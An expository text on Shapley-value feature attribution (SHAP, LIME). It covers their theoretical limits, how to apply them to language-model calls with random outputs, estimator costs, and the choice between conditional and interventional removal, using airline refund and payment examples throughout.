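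Text offers even more choices. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) replace phrases with neutral wording. They used FinBERT, a language model for financial text, to score the sentiment of a sentence about a company that had reported strong quarterly earnings. The sentence scored about 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their neutral version, which mentioned only a financial statement for the year, scored −0.04. The word "strong" received 0.95 of the 0.98 difference. If they had replaced "strong" with "weak" instead of deleting it, the comparison sentence would presumably have scored lower, leaving a larger difference to divide.

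The axioms show how to divide a payoff once somebody has defined it, but they do not settle which comparison should define it, and that choice can decide which feature ranks highest. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the appealing mathematics does not carry over smoothly to explanation. Fixing the problems adds complexity, such as the need to reason about causes. For example, if gold members of the airline usually buy insurance, SHAP's own removal rule can give credit to gold membership even if the program never reads it. They also argue that Shapley values are not a natural fit for what people want from explanations. The sickness study does not rule out this objection, because agreement on simple stories does not show that people can use the scores to predict or change a model's output.

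### What both tools take for granted

LIME and SHAP both need the system's output to be a single number. The refund program outputs one, but a written reply to a customer must first be converted to one, for instance 1 for a refund and 0 for a refusal. The scores then don't explain anything in the reply that the number leaves out.

LIME and SHAP also assume that the system always gives the same output for the same input. If the same request can give 0.9 on one run and 0.6 on the next, the difference between two runs may have nothing to do with the part that the tool removed. Even when the system's output is repeatable, the scores can vary between runs because the tools use random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

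The list of features has to be complete before LIME or SHAP starts, but an agent adds to its own input as it runs. Removing any feature must also leave a sensible input, because a system may respond to a mangled sentence in ways that have little to do with the missing word.

The airline's team of agents breaks all of these conditions to some degree. But critics have also proved results about systems that meet them.

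### Scores do not show what a small change would do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models, a positive SHAP score is not enough to conclude that increasing the feature will raise the output.

A program whose only input is the number of hours since booking shows why. Suppose a customer writes after 96 hours. With a single input, efficiency makes the SHAP score equal to the program's output for 96 hours minus its average output over past requests. One version of the program returns 0.5 for every request between 90 and 100 hours. Another version's output climbs steeply over the same range and is 0.5 at 96 hours. If both have an average output of 0.2, the SHAP score is +0.3 for both. The score therefore cannot distinguish the flat version, where waiting another hour would change nothing, from the steep one,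 where it would change the output a lot.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs under the following conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline set of inputs.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
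- The feature varies over a continuous range, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways in question near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

SHAP is complete and linear, but the theorem does not cover LIME. Take any test that uses only the score to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects falling when the model is falling, and its specificity is the chance that it does not report falling when the model is rising, each for the model on which the test does worst. Then

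$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of one half each, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A real model may be nothing like the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, they found that under mild conditions the score's sign differs from the slope's between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP scores were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but not on images. Their version of LIME made small random changes to numerical inputs, so its results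 may not carry over to the version that deletes words.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose scores do reveal how they behave. It also does not directly apply to the two-fact refund program or to deleting a word, because something that is either present or absent cannot change by a small amount. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. However, the sickness score shows that a positive score can also mislead about a yes-or-no feature.

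People use SHAP scores to predict the effect of small changes. A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores divide up the difference from a baseline and were never meant for this, which is a good defence of the mathematics but not of the practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

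The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to put the question to the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and an engineer wants to detect whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. A test that queries the model at $n$ random points in that range raises no false alarms and has a sensitivity of

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

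With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries find the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Ten features need an estimated 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. For the insured customer, one extra query is enough. Running the program without the insurance gives 0.4.

### High scores for facts that could not matter

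Shapley values give zero to a feature that never changes the payoff of any coalition. However, Huang and Marques-Silva show that a feature can be irrelevant to a prediction in the logical sense and still get a nonzero score.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set.

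Their smallest example can be restated as another airline's refund rule. Business passengers get a refund if they gave notice, and economy passengers get one if they have insurance. A business passenger who has insurance but gave no notice is refused a refund. The cabin and the lack of notice are enough to force the refusal, so the insurance is irrelevant. But if all eight combinations of facts are equally likely and SHAP averages over the missing ones, the insurance still scores +0.125, because SHAP includes coalitions in which the cabin is unknown. When nothing is known about a passenger, the chance of a refund is one half, and learning that the passenger has insurance raises it to three quarters.

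A relevant feature can also score exactly zero. If the same passenger had given notice, the airline would have paid. The cabin and the notice together are sufficient for that result, so the cabin is relevant. Its score is still zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree whose output is 1 only when feature 1 is off and exactly one of three other features is on. With all four off, the output is 0, and the other three being off is enough to guarantee that, whether feature 1 is on or off. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but it scores +0.172, while each of the others scores −0.120.

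Huang and Marques-Silva checked how common this is across all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. A function counts even if this happens for only one of its 16 possible inputs, so the share of individual inputs affected was lower, at about 10%. Marques-Silva and Huang found that an irrelevant feature had the highest score in about 0.2% of cases. For decision trees trained on six public datasets, the share of inputs with an irrelevant feature ranked too high ranged from 3% to 59%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

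These results assume that features are yes-or-no, that all combinations of them are equally likely, and that a feature is removed by averaging over its values. One defence of the scores is that their signs matter, so feature 1's positive score means that it pushed the output towards 1 but the other features outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because feature 1 played no part in setting the output to 0 and could not have helped to change it.

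The dispute is over what a score should measure. SHAP measures how each fact shifts the expected output while other facts are still unknown, and in that sense the insurance counts in the passenger's favour. A passenger who wants to know why the airline refused needs the facts that were sufficient for the refusal, and any score for the insurance other than zero would mislead them. The logical approach requires a guarantee over every possible input, which is feasible for a small decision tree but hardly for a model that reads free text. Huang and Marques-Silva propose scoring features by how often they appear in irreducible sufficient sets, with more credit for smaller sets, but the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

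### What the scores are still good for

Given a payoff and a removal rule, exact Shapley values still add up to the whole difference in payoff between the input and the baseline. Chen and Guo also prove that, when scores use a fixed baseline, a phrase cannot have a negative score if it gives at least as high an output as its neutral replacement in every context. A negative score for "strong" would therefore prove that the word gives a lower output than its replacement in at least one context, which an analyst could then look for. This helps when people already know whether a word should raise or lower the output.

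Ranking features requires more caution, especially when they are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because which feature matters more can differ between equally good models. The proof also has a version that a computer can check.

The scores are probably most useful for suggesting what to test. A 300-word request has far too many combinations of words to try them all, and a list of ten high-scoring words gives an engineer somewhere to start. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME this way on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right for 94% of messages it had not seen before, which would have persuaded many people to trust it. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message's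 header. Ribeiro and colleagues then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and that 99% of those were about atheism. The LIME scores led them to the word, but the count in the training data explained why the classifier had learned to rely on it.

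## Scoring one language-model call when its output is random

Suppose the airline replaces the refund program with a single call to a language model, which reads the customer's request and answers yes or no. Over many runs, its share of yes answers matches the program's numbers: 20% with neither fact, 50% with only the insurance (A), 40% with only the illness (B) and 90% with both. The Shapley values are still 0.40 for the insurance and 0.30 for the illness, but the engineer sees only a yes or a no from each run and so has to estimate them.

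Before estimating anything, the engineer must choose the parts to score, the removal rule and the payoff. The engineer must also decide how many times to run each coalition and whether to store and reuse the results.

### Words, sentences or facts

The customer's request has 24 words in three sentences. Scoring it exactly would take 16,777,216 coalitions by word, but only eight by sentence. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, score individual tokens or short strings. This shows fine detail but requires sampling a small share of the coalitions. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, prefer sentences because a word alone is ambiguous and a sentence expresses a complete thought.

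Sentences can be too coarse, though. The customer's third sentence mentions both the travel insurance and the gold membership, and only the insurance matters under the rules. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with sentences, then splits only the important ones into phrases or words. For this request, the engineer would score three sentences, then split the third in two, which makes four parts and 16 coalitions.

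Another option is to list the facts in the request and write a new prompt for each combination of them. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) does this with lists of medical symptoms and suggests that a model's reasoning steps could also be features. Facts are easier to interpret than words, but someone has to list them, and any fact left out gets no score. The airline's rules and the instruction to answer yes or no should stay in every prompt, because removing them changes the task.

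### Deleting or replacing

Deleting a part is the simplest removal rule. It works better for sentences than for words, since deleting only "insurance" would leave "I have travel and I'm a gold member". Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the part with either a mask symbol or text from another language model. Chen and Guo replace it with a neutral phrase.

A replacement keeps the text readable but adds new content. If "My mother has gone into hospital" becomes "My mother has gone on holiday", the score measures what would have happened if the fact had been different, whereas deleting the sentence measures what would have happened if the customer had not mentioned it. The customer and the auditor may want different scores.

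*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of removal rule matters for models that answer questions about images. It compares six rules, including blurring the image, painting it grey and stopping the model from attending to the missing part. For each of 100 questions, the paper uses the scores to calculate how much the answer depended on the text rather than the image. This measure changed with the rule, but the questions stayed in much the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 with the paper's preferred rule. Rankings of parts within one request may be less robust than rankings of whole questions, so an engineer would do well to try two rules.

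### Probability, similarity or a plain yes

If the software reports the model's token probabilities, the engineer can read the chance of a yes from a single run of each coalition. This removes the sampling noise, so four runs give the exact Shapley values. The method only works if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first, because otherwise the chance of a yes depends on which reasoning it sampled.

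*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole replies. It keeps the model's original reply, deletes random sets of sentences from the source text, and calculates how probable the same reply would now be. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), each set of deletions requires one forward pass, a single reading of the text with no new reply to generate. *ContextCite* converts the probability $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear model with the lasso, as LIME does. In one example, it needed only 32 sets of deletions for a text of 98 sentences, because a reply usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

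The probability of an exact reply covers only one wording. A reply of 50 tokens, each with a 90% chance, has a probability of about 0.5%, and a fact that changes only the wording still gets a score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues can also score one statement within a reply, with the earlier part held fixed, but this measures only a fact's direct effect on that statement. If the reply first states that the insurance does not apply and then refuses the refund, a score for the refusal alone misses any influence that passed through the first statement.

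Many companies that sell access to a model return only text, so a common payoff is the similarity between the new reply and the original. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compare the words in the two replies and give rare words more weight. By word counts alone, "The refund is approved" has a similarity of 0.89 to "The refund is not approved" and 0 to "We will return your money", on a scale from 0 to 1. Naudot and colleagues compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but a negated sentence can still be close to the original.

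Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several such measures, including one that estimates whether the original reply implies the new one. Some gave explanations close to those computed from the model's own probabilities. Their tasks were summarising and answering questions from a text, where two replies that share most of their content usually mean much the same thing. A refund decision can depend on one word, so the better payoff is 1 for a refund and 0 for a refusal.

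A similarity payoff also depends on which reply the engineer saved. With both facts present, one run in ten ends in a refusal. If the engineer saved a refusal, facts that favour a refund would tend to get negative scores. It helps to rerun the unchanged request several times first to see how much its replies differ from one another. A drop in similarity no larger than that is weak evidence that the missing part mattered.

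### How many runs a score needs

A yes-or-no payoff is clear but noisy. If a coalition has a chance $p$ of a yes, a single run has variance $p(1-p)$. The insurance's score is half the sum of two differences, and those differences use all four coalitions once. With $m$ runs of each coalition, its variance is

$$\frac{0.16 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.09}{4m} = \frac{0.185}{m}$$

With one run of each coalition, the standard deviation is 0.43, larger than the score of 0.40 that the engineer wants to measure. With 100 runs of each, it falls to 0.043.

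Telling which fact matters more is harder. If the engineer uses the same runs for both scores, most terms cancel and the difference between the scores is just the payoff for A alone minus the payoff for B alone. The true gap is 0.1 and its variance is $(0.25 + 0.24)/m$. For the gap to equal two standard errors,

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.49}{m}} = 0.1, \qquad m = 196$$

That makes 784 runs for the four coalitions. With that many runs, the engineer would rank the two facts in the wrong order only about 2% of the time, but the measured gap would still be less than two standard errors in about half of all attempts. For the gap to exceed two standard errors in 80% of attempts, the engineer would need about 400 runs of each coalition.

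Setting the temperature to zero removes this noise, but the scores then describe a different system from the one that answers customers. The model would always give its more probable answer, so the payoffs of 0.2 and 0.4 would become 0 and the 0.9 would become 1. In the coalition with only the insurance, yes and no are equally probable. If the model answers yes there, the insurance scores 1 and the illness 0, and if it answers no, both score 0.5.

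### Fresh draws or stored answers

The Shapley formula uses each coalition several times, once for every fact that could join or leave it. Naudot and colleagues studied what happens to the axioms when the model may answer differently each time. They compared four ways to compute the scores:

| Method | Runs for ten facts | Efficiency | Equal scores for equal facts | Zero for a useless fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
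| Fresh draw at every use | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached: one stored answer per coalition | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three facts | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

With $n$ facts, drawing a new output each time takes on the order of $n \cdot 2^n$ runs, and caching outputs reduces this to $2^n$. The sliding window computes Shapley values for a small number $w$ of neighbouring facts at a time, keeping every other fact in the prompt, then averages each fact's scores over the windows that contain it. This takes about $2^w(n-w+1)$ runs. Leave-one-out deletes one fact at a time from the full request.

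The shortcuts violate efficiency even when the model is not random. For the refund call, leave-one-out gives the insurance 0.5 and the illness 0.4, which add up to 0.9, although the chance of a refund rose by only 0.70. The sliding window also makes a fact's score depend on its position in the list. Suppose a refund requires facts a, b and c, and the request ends with an irrelevant fact d. A window of two gives a and b 0.5 each and c 0.75, although all three are equally necessary.

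Fresh draws lose efficiency for a different reason, which is that each score uses its own runs. Suppose that in the runs for the insurance's score, the model answers yes when given only the insurance or both facts, and no otherwise. The insurance scores 1. In the fresh runs for the illness's score, the model answers yes when given only the illness or both facts, and no otherwise, so the illness also scores 1. The total is 2, although the payoff can never rise by more than 1. Over many repetitions these differences average out, because every draw for a given coalition has the same expected value, so the expected total is exactly 0.70. Naudot and colleagues are right that averaging repeated runs does not restore efficiency, but it makes the gap small. The total's standard deviation is 0.61 with one run per use and 0.061 with 100.

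The "Yes" entries for equal facts and useless facts depend on a condition that Naudot and colleagues state. A useless fact scores zero if adding it never changes the *observed* payoffs, but when answers are random, it nearly always seems to change some. If the refund call includes gold membership as a third fact that makes no difference, and each coalition is run once, the score for gold membership averages zero over repeated analyses but has a standard deviation of 0.29. In a single analysis, it can easily look as important as the illness.

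Caching does not solve this, because the same request with and without the gold membership counts as two coalitions, each with its own stored answer. Suppose the stored answers in the two-fact case are no with neither fact, yes with the insurance alone, no with the illness alone and yes with both. The insurance then scores 1 and the illness 0. If the model had answered no for the insurance alone, which was equally likely, both would have scored 0.5. Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom, but neither is close to 0.40 and 0.30. The axioms hold for the table of stored answers, which is one random sample of the model's behaviour. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model look less random to users than it is.

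Storing many answers for each coalition in a table avoids most of this. Scores computed from the averages still satisfy efficiency, and the spread of the stored answers gives an error bar for every score. Sharing the table between facts also reduces the number of runs needed to separate the insurance from the illness, from 1,184 with fresh draws for each fact to 784.

Naudot and colleagues tested the four methods on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. They gave it lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, then removed symptoms and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. They treated the fresh-draw scores as the gold standard and measured how closely the other methods' scores pointed in the same direction. As the number of symptoms changed, this agreement was steadiest for cached scores, fluctuated most for leave-one-out, and fell in between for a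 window of three. From four to ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for the fresh-draw and cached methods and roughly linearly for the other two.

The timings support the theory, although they come from only two runs for each number of symptoms. The comparison of scores is weaker evidence. Fresh-draw scores are random, and the test does not include a second set to show how closely two sets would agree. The measure of agreement ignores size, so scores twice as large as the fresh-draw scores would still have matched perfectly. The temperature was also low, and the output of a customer-service model running at temperature 1 would probably vary more. Naudot and colleagues used one model because they meant the test to illustrate their proofs, which it does.

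### From two facts to ten

Ten facts form 1,024 coalitions. Running each coalition 196 times would take 200,704 calls, and drawing new samples for every fact would take about two million.

An engineer can manage with far fewer, because each score averages over 512 comparisons, which cancels much of the noise. Even if every answer were as random as a coin toss, with six runs of each coalition, or 6,144 calls, a difference of 0.1 between two facts' scores would equal two standard errors. However, ten facts that share a total of 0.70 average only 0.07 each, so many of the gaps will be smaller than 0.1. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.02 needs about 150,000 calls.

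Comparing just two of the ten facts is much cheaper. The difference between their Shapley values is

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big]$$

where $S$ is a random group of the other eight facts. The engineer picks its size from 0 to 8 with equal probability, picks that many facts at random, and runs the request once with fact $i$ added and once with fact $j$ added. Two hundred such groups, or 400 calls, bring the standard error down to 0.05. The same number would do for 20 facts or 50.

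TokenSHAP has to score many more parts than this. Horovicz and Goldshmidt remove each token once, add a random sample of other coalitions, and score each token by subtracting the average similarity without it from the average with it. This weights all the sampled coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition *size* the same total weight, so the results can differ from Shapley values even if the sample includes every coalition. Horovicz and Goldshmidt attribute some variation in scores between runs to the choice of coalitions, but the model's own sampling adds to it.

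TokenSHAP's main test inserted random words into prompts, on the assumption that they should score low. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones on average, compared with 0.019 when a language model rated the words. But purely random scores, which should show no difference on average, produced a difference of 0.017, about half as large as TokenSHAP's.

### Faster estimators

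Most recent work on speed tries to get accurate scores from fewer coalitions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it helps to run each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the parts it leaves out. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the differences within such pairs. In the refund call, the insurance alone and the illness alone are complements, as are both facts and neither, so

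$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[(0.9 - 0.2) + (0.5 - 0.4)\big] = 0.40$$

Their method, OddSHAP, fits a model to these differences alone. It first uses decision trees to find which combinations of parts matter. *ShaplEIG (2026)* notes that a tree model's own Shapley values need a correction, since they may not approach the right answer even with unlimited data. OddSHAP avoids this problem by using the trees only to choose the terms of a regression. On eight test problems with about 100 runs per part, it had the best average rank of 11 methods. On one of these problems, which involved a small language model with 14 input parts, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.000046, compared with 0.00062 for averaging over random orders. A method that corrects a tree model did better, at 0.000031.

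*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions as it goes along. It estimates every untested payoff, along with the uncertainty, and next runs the pair of coalitions expected to reveal most about the scores. Across the test problems, it needed up to about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. The extra calculation was worthwhile when a single run took at least a tenth of a second, as calls to large language models usually do. Its lead was less clear on the text problem, where its average rank was 2.9 with 256 runs and improved to 1.7 with 8,192.

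These gains apply to payoffs that come out the same every time. ShapleyOG drops a coalition from its list of candidates after one run, so it cannot detect variation between runs. An engineer with a yes-or-no payoff would have to average several runs of each coalition before passing the result to ShapleyOG. A better choice of coalitions also cannot remove the noise in the answers. When the answers are close to fifty-fifty, an unbiased comparison of two facts that differ by 0.1 still takes about 400 calls.

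Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues avoid most of the runs by training a second network, Seq2SHAP, to predict the scores. Seq2SHAP needs two runs of the model it explains, compared with 1,500 for their reference version of Kernel SHAP, and takes 0.13 seconds, compared with 23 for Kernel SHAP. But it uses the model's internal numbers, so it cannot explain a model that returns only text.

They also checked the axioms on 32 examples that the network had not seen in training. The predicted scores added up almost exactly to the right total, but only because the method shifts them until they do, so this isn't evidence that the individual scores are right. A more informative check used parts that hardly changed the payoff in any tested coalition. These parts still received scores of about a fifth of the typical spread, similar to Kernel SHAP's, though the check is rough because only five parts met the strictest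 definition of "hardly". For pairs of parts with nearly equal effects, the two scores differed about half as much under Seq2SHAP as under Kernel SHAP.

For models that return only text, Rezaee and colleagues train two networks on a collection of prompts and replies. The first learns to tell the model's real prompt-reply pairs from mismatched ones. The second learns to pick out the prompt sentences that keep a chosen part of the reply recognisable as a match. After training, explaining a reply requires no calls to the original model. But they describe the method as observational, not causal. It learns which sentences tend to go with which replies, so the engineer would still have to test the chosen sentences by deleting them.

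## Explaining a judgement that is itself a probability

In the refund call, 90% was the share of runs in which the language model answered yes. A system can also give a probability as its answer. Suppose a customer's payment for a flight change fails, and the airline's diagnostic program outputs a 53% chance that the card has expired.

This number involves three kinds of uncertainty. The 53% expresses the program's uncertainty about the card. If a language model produces the number, the output may also be random, so a second run could give 60%. Finally, the scores that an engineer computes to explain the 53% contain errors, because they come from a limited number of runs and a formula that may fit the program badly. Rerunning the program shows how much its output varies and makes the scores more precise, but it provides no new information about the card.

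### How one cause explains away another

Assume that a payment fails if the card has expired or the bank is down, and never for any other reason. Each problem has a 10% chance, independently of the other, so a payment fails with a chance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{expired} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.1}{0.19} = 0.526$$

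The booking agent now learns that the bank is down. Every payment fails during an outage, whether or not the card has expired, so the failure is no longer evidence about the card, and the chance that it has expired returns to 0.1. Statisticians call this explaining away. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) stresses that the causes must be substitutes, each able to produce the effect alone. If a payment failed only when the card had expired and the bank was also down, a failure would prove both, and learning of the outage would not change the chance that the card had expired.

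Taking the chance of an expired card as the payoff, the Shapley values of the two clues are

$$\phi_{\text{failed}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.526-0.1)+(0.1-0.1)\big] = +0.213$$

$$\phi_{\text{bank down}} = \tfrac12\big[(0.1-0.1)+(0.1-0.526)\big] = -0.213$$

An outage alone is no evidence about whether the card has expired, but it still scores −0.213. The score is right in the sense that the outage cancelled the suspicion that the failure raised. But someone who saw only the scores might conclude that customers are less likely to have expired cards whenever their bank is down.

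Switching to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, does not help, although it is the usual scale for evidence because independent clues add up on it. Each clue adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A failure is certain if the card has expired and has a 10% chance otherwise, so its ratio is 10 and it adds 2.30. The Shapley values in log-odds are half that size, +1.15 for the failure and −1.15 for the outage.

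A different program might weigh two independent clues about the card. One is 3.16 times as likely if the card has expired, and the other is 3.16 times as likely if it has not. These clues also score +1.15 and −1.15.

| Evidence the program has | Failure, then outage | Two independent clues |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clue | 10% | 10% |
| First clue only | 52.6% | 26.0% |
| Second clue only | 10% | 3.4% |
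| Both clues | 10% | 10% |

The two programs reason differently and would give different answers if the first clue were missing, but their explanations are identical. On the probability scale, the explanations would differ, because the independent clues score only ±0.113. But independent clues with ratios of about 7.1 and 1/7.1 would score ±0.213, the same as the failure and the outage.

### Scales and interactions

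With three or more clues, the scale can even change which one ranks higher. Suppose a fraud check gives a 10% chance of fraud for a new device alone and 1% for a foreign address alone. If the purchase is also large, the chances are 50% with the new device and 65% with the foreign address. Using the formula for comparing two facts from the refund call, the device's score minus the address's score is

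$$\tfrac12(0.10-0.01)+\tfrac12(0.50-0.65) = -0.03$$

in probabilities, but +0.89 in log-odds. Going from 1% to 10% is a small step in probability and a large one in log-odds. Probabilities suit an engineer who wants to know how a clue changes the expected number of blocked payments, and log-odds suit one who wants to know how strongly the program treats it as evidence. Either way, the explanation should name the scale.

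Interaction scores restore the information that single scores lose. In log-odds, the failure alone adds 2.30, the outage alone adds 0, and their interaction is −2.30. The independent clues add +1.15 and −1.15, with an interaction of 0. With the starting value, these numbers are enough to reconstruct every row of the table. But ten clues have 45 pairs and 1,013 possible interactions of any size, so a complete list would be as long as the table of payoffs it summarises. Interactions also depend on the scale. In probabilities, the independent clues have an interaction of −0.09, although neither affects the other's strength as evidence.

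### Removing a clue that depends on another

The payoffs so far are the probabilities that the program would give with less evidence. Averaging its output over the values a missing clue could take, weighted by how likely each value is given the known clues, produces the same numbers. This is SHAP's original rule, now called conditional removal. A common shortcut, called interventional removal, treats the features as independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two rules agree only when the features are independent.

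An outage and a failed payment are far from independent. Suppose the program always needs both inputs. For a failed payment with the bank up, it returns 1, since only the card can be to blame. If the engineer keeps the failure and draws the bank's status from its ordinary distribution, the bank is up 90% of the time, and the average output is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91$$

Conditional removal gives 0.526, because it allows for outages being common among failed payments.

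Removing the failure causes a worse problem. The engineer keeps the outage and draws the payment's result, which is a success 81% of the time. No payment can succeed while the bank is down, so the program has no sensible answer for that input. The explanation would still depend largely on what the program returns for it. The failure's score is +0.45 if the program returns 0 and +0.04 if it returns 1.

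Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP to conditional removal for this reason. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. They also propose adding up the scores of features that depend on one another and reporting only the total.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the opposing case, that an explanation should describe the program's own causal workings. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, however the features are related in the outside world. The paper's example is a program that copies its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs always agree, and both are 1 half of the time. When both are 1, conditional removal gives each input +0.25, because learning either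 one reveals the output. Interventional removal gives +0.5 to the first and 0 to the second.

However, a score of zero for an ignored input is not always reassuring. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but interventional removal gave sex an overall score of zero. The other features evidently carried enough of the same information. Conditional removal, by contrast, gave both networks similar explanations.

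Experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because researchers often measure error against the values that one of the methods is designed to produce. In their tests on linear models, Janzing and colleagues treat each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the truth, which is exactly what interventional removal gives. Aas and colleagues treat the conditional values as the truth. Frye and colleagues used a more independent standard. They generated outliers whose first five features broke a pattern that all 20 features normally followed, and checked whether those five received the highest scores. Interventional removal failed this test in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often. But the test concerns a pattern across features, where interventional removal is weakest.

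In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they picked the features by interventional scores than by conditional ones. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that picks a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave credit to informative genes that the model had left out. The loan test suits a program whose inputs can change one at a time, but a real applicant who gets a better job may change several at once.

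Conditional removal usually suits a judgement about probabilities. Frye and colleagues show that, for a perfect model, the payoff under conditional removal is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the chance of the outcome given only the known clues. An engineer looking for a bug in how the program handles the bank's status would want interventional removal instead. Users may not notice which method their software uses. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, default to interventional removal, while *shapr* (2025) describes a package for conditional scores.

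A third rule, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), sets a feature to a chosen value and lets the consequences follow. Setting the bank to "down" makes the payment fail, so the impossible case of a payment succeeding while the bank is down never arises. Setting the payment to "failed" doesn't change the probability that the bank is down. The scores are then +0.405 and −0.405, but the engineer must know the causal structure to compute them.

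When a language model reads the evidence as text, the engineer can delete a sentence instead of choosing replacement values. If the model reasoned with perfect consistency and treated the deleted information as simply unknown, the result would match conditional removal. But a missing sentence can be informative. For example, a report on a failed payment that never mentions the bank may suggest that the bank is working.

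### Why exact scores can be out of reach

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proved that, when features are independent, computing exact SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a modest amount of extra work. One direction follows from efficiency, because subtracting the sum of the scores from the model's output gives the average.

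The other direction uses averages to find the scores. Let $v_k$ be the total payoff of all coalitions of size $k$, for a model $G$ with $n$ yes-or-no features that are all present. If each feature's probability $p$ of being present changes to $\frac{p+z}{1+z}$ for some positive number $z$, the new average output $\mathbb{E}_z[G]$ satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k = (1+z)^n\, \mathbb{E}_z[G]$$

For the refund program, averaging over past requests gave payoffs of 0.41, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.90. With $z = 1$, the probability of insurance rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the probability of a sick relative rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the average output becomes 0.635. Multiplying this by four gives 2.54, the sum of the four payoffs. Three different values of $z$ give three equations, enough to find the total payoff for each coalition size. Doing this once with a feature fixed as present and once with it fixed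 as absent gives the totals needed to compute that feature's Shapley value.

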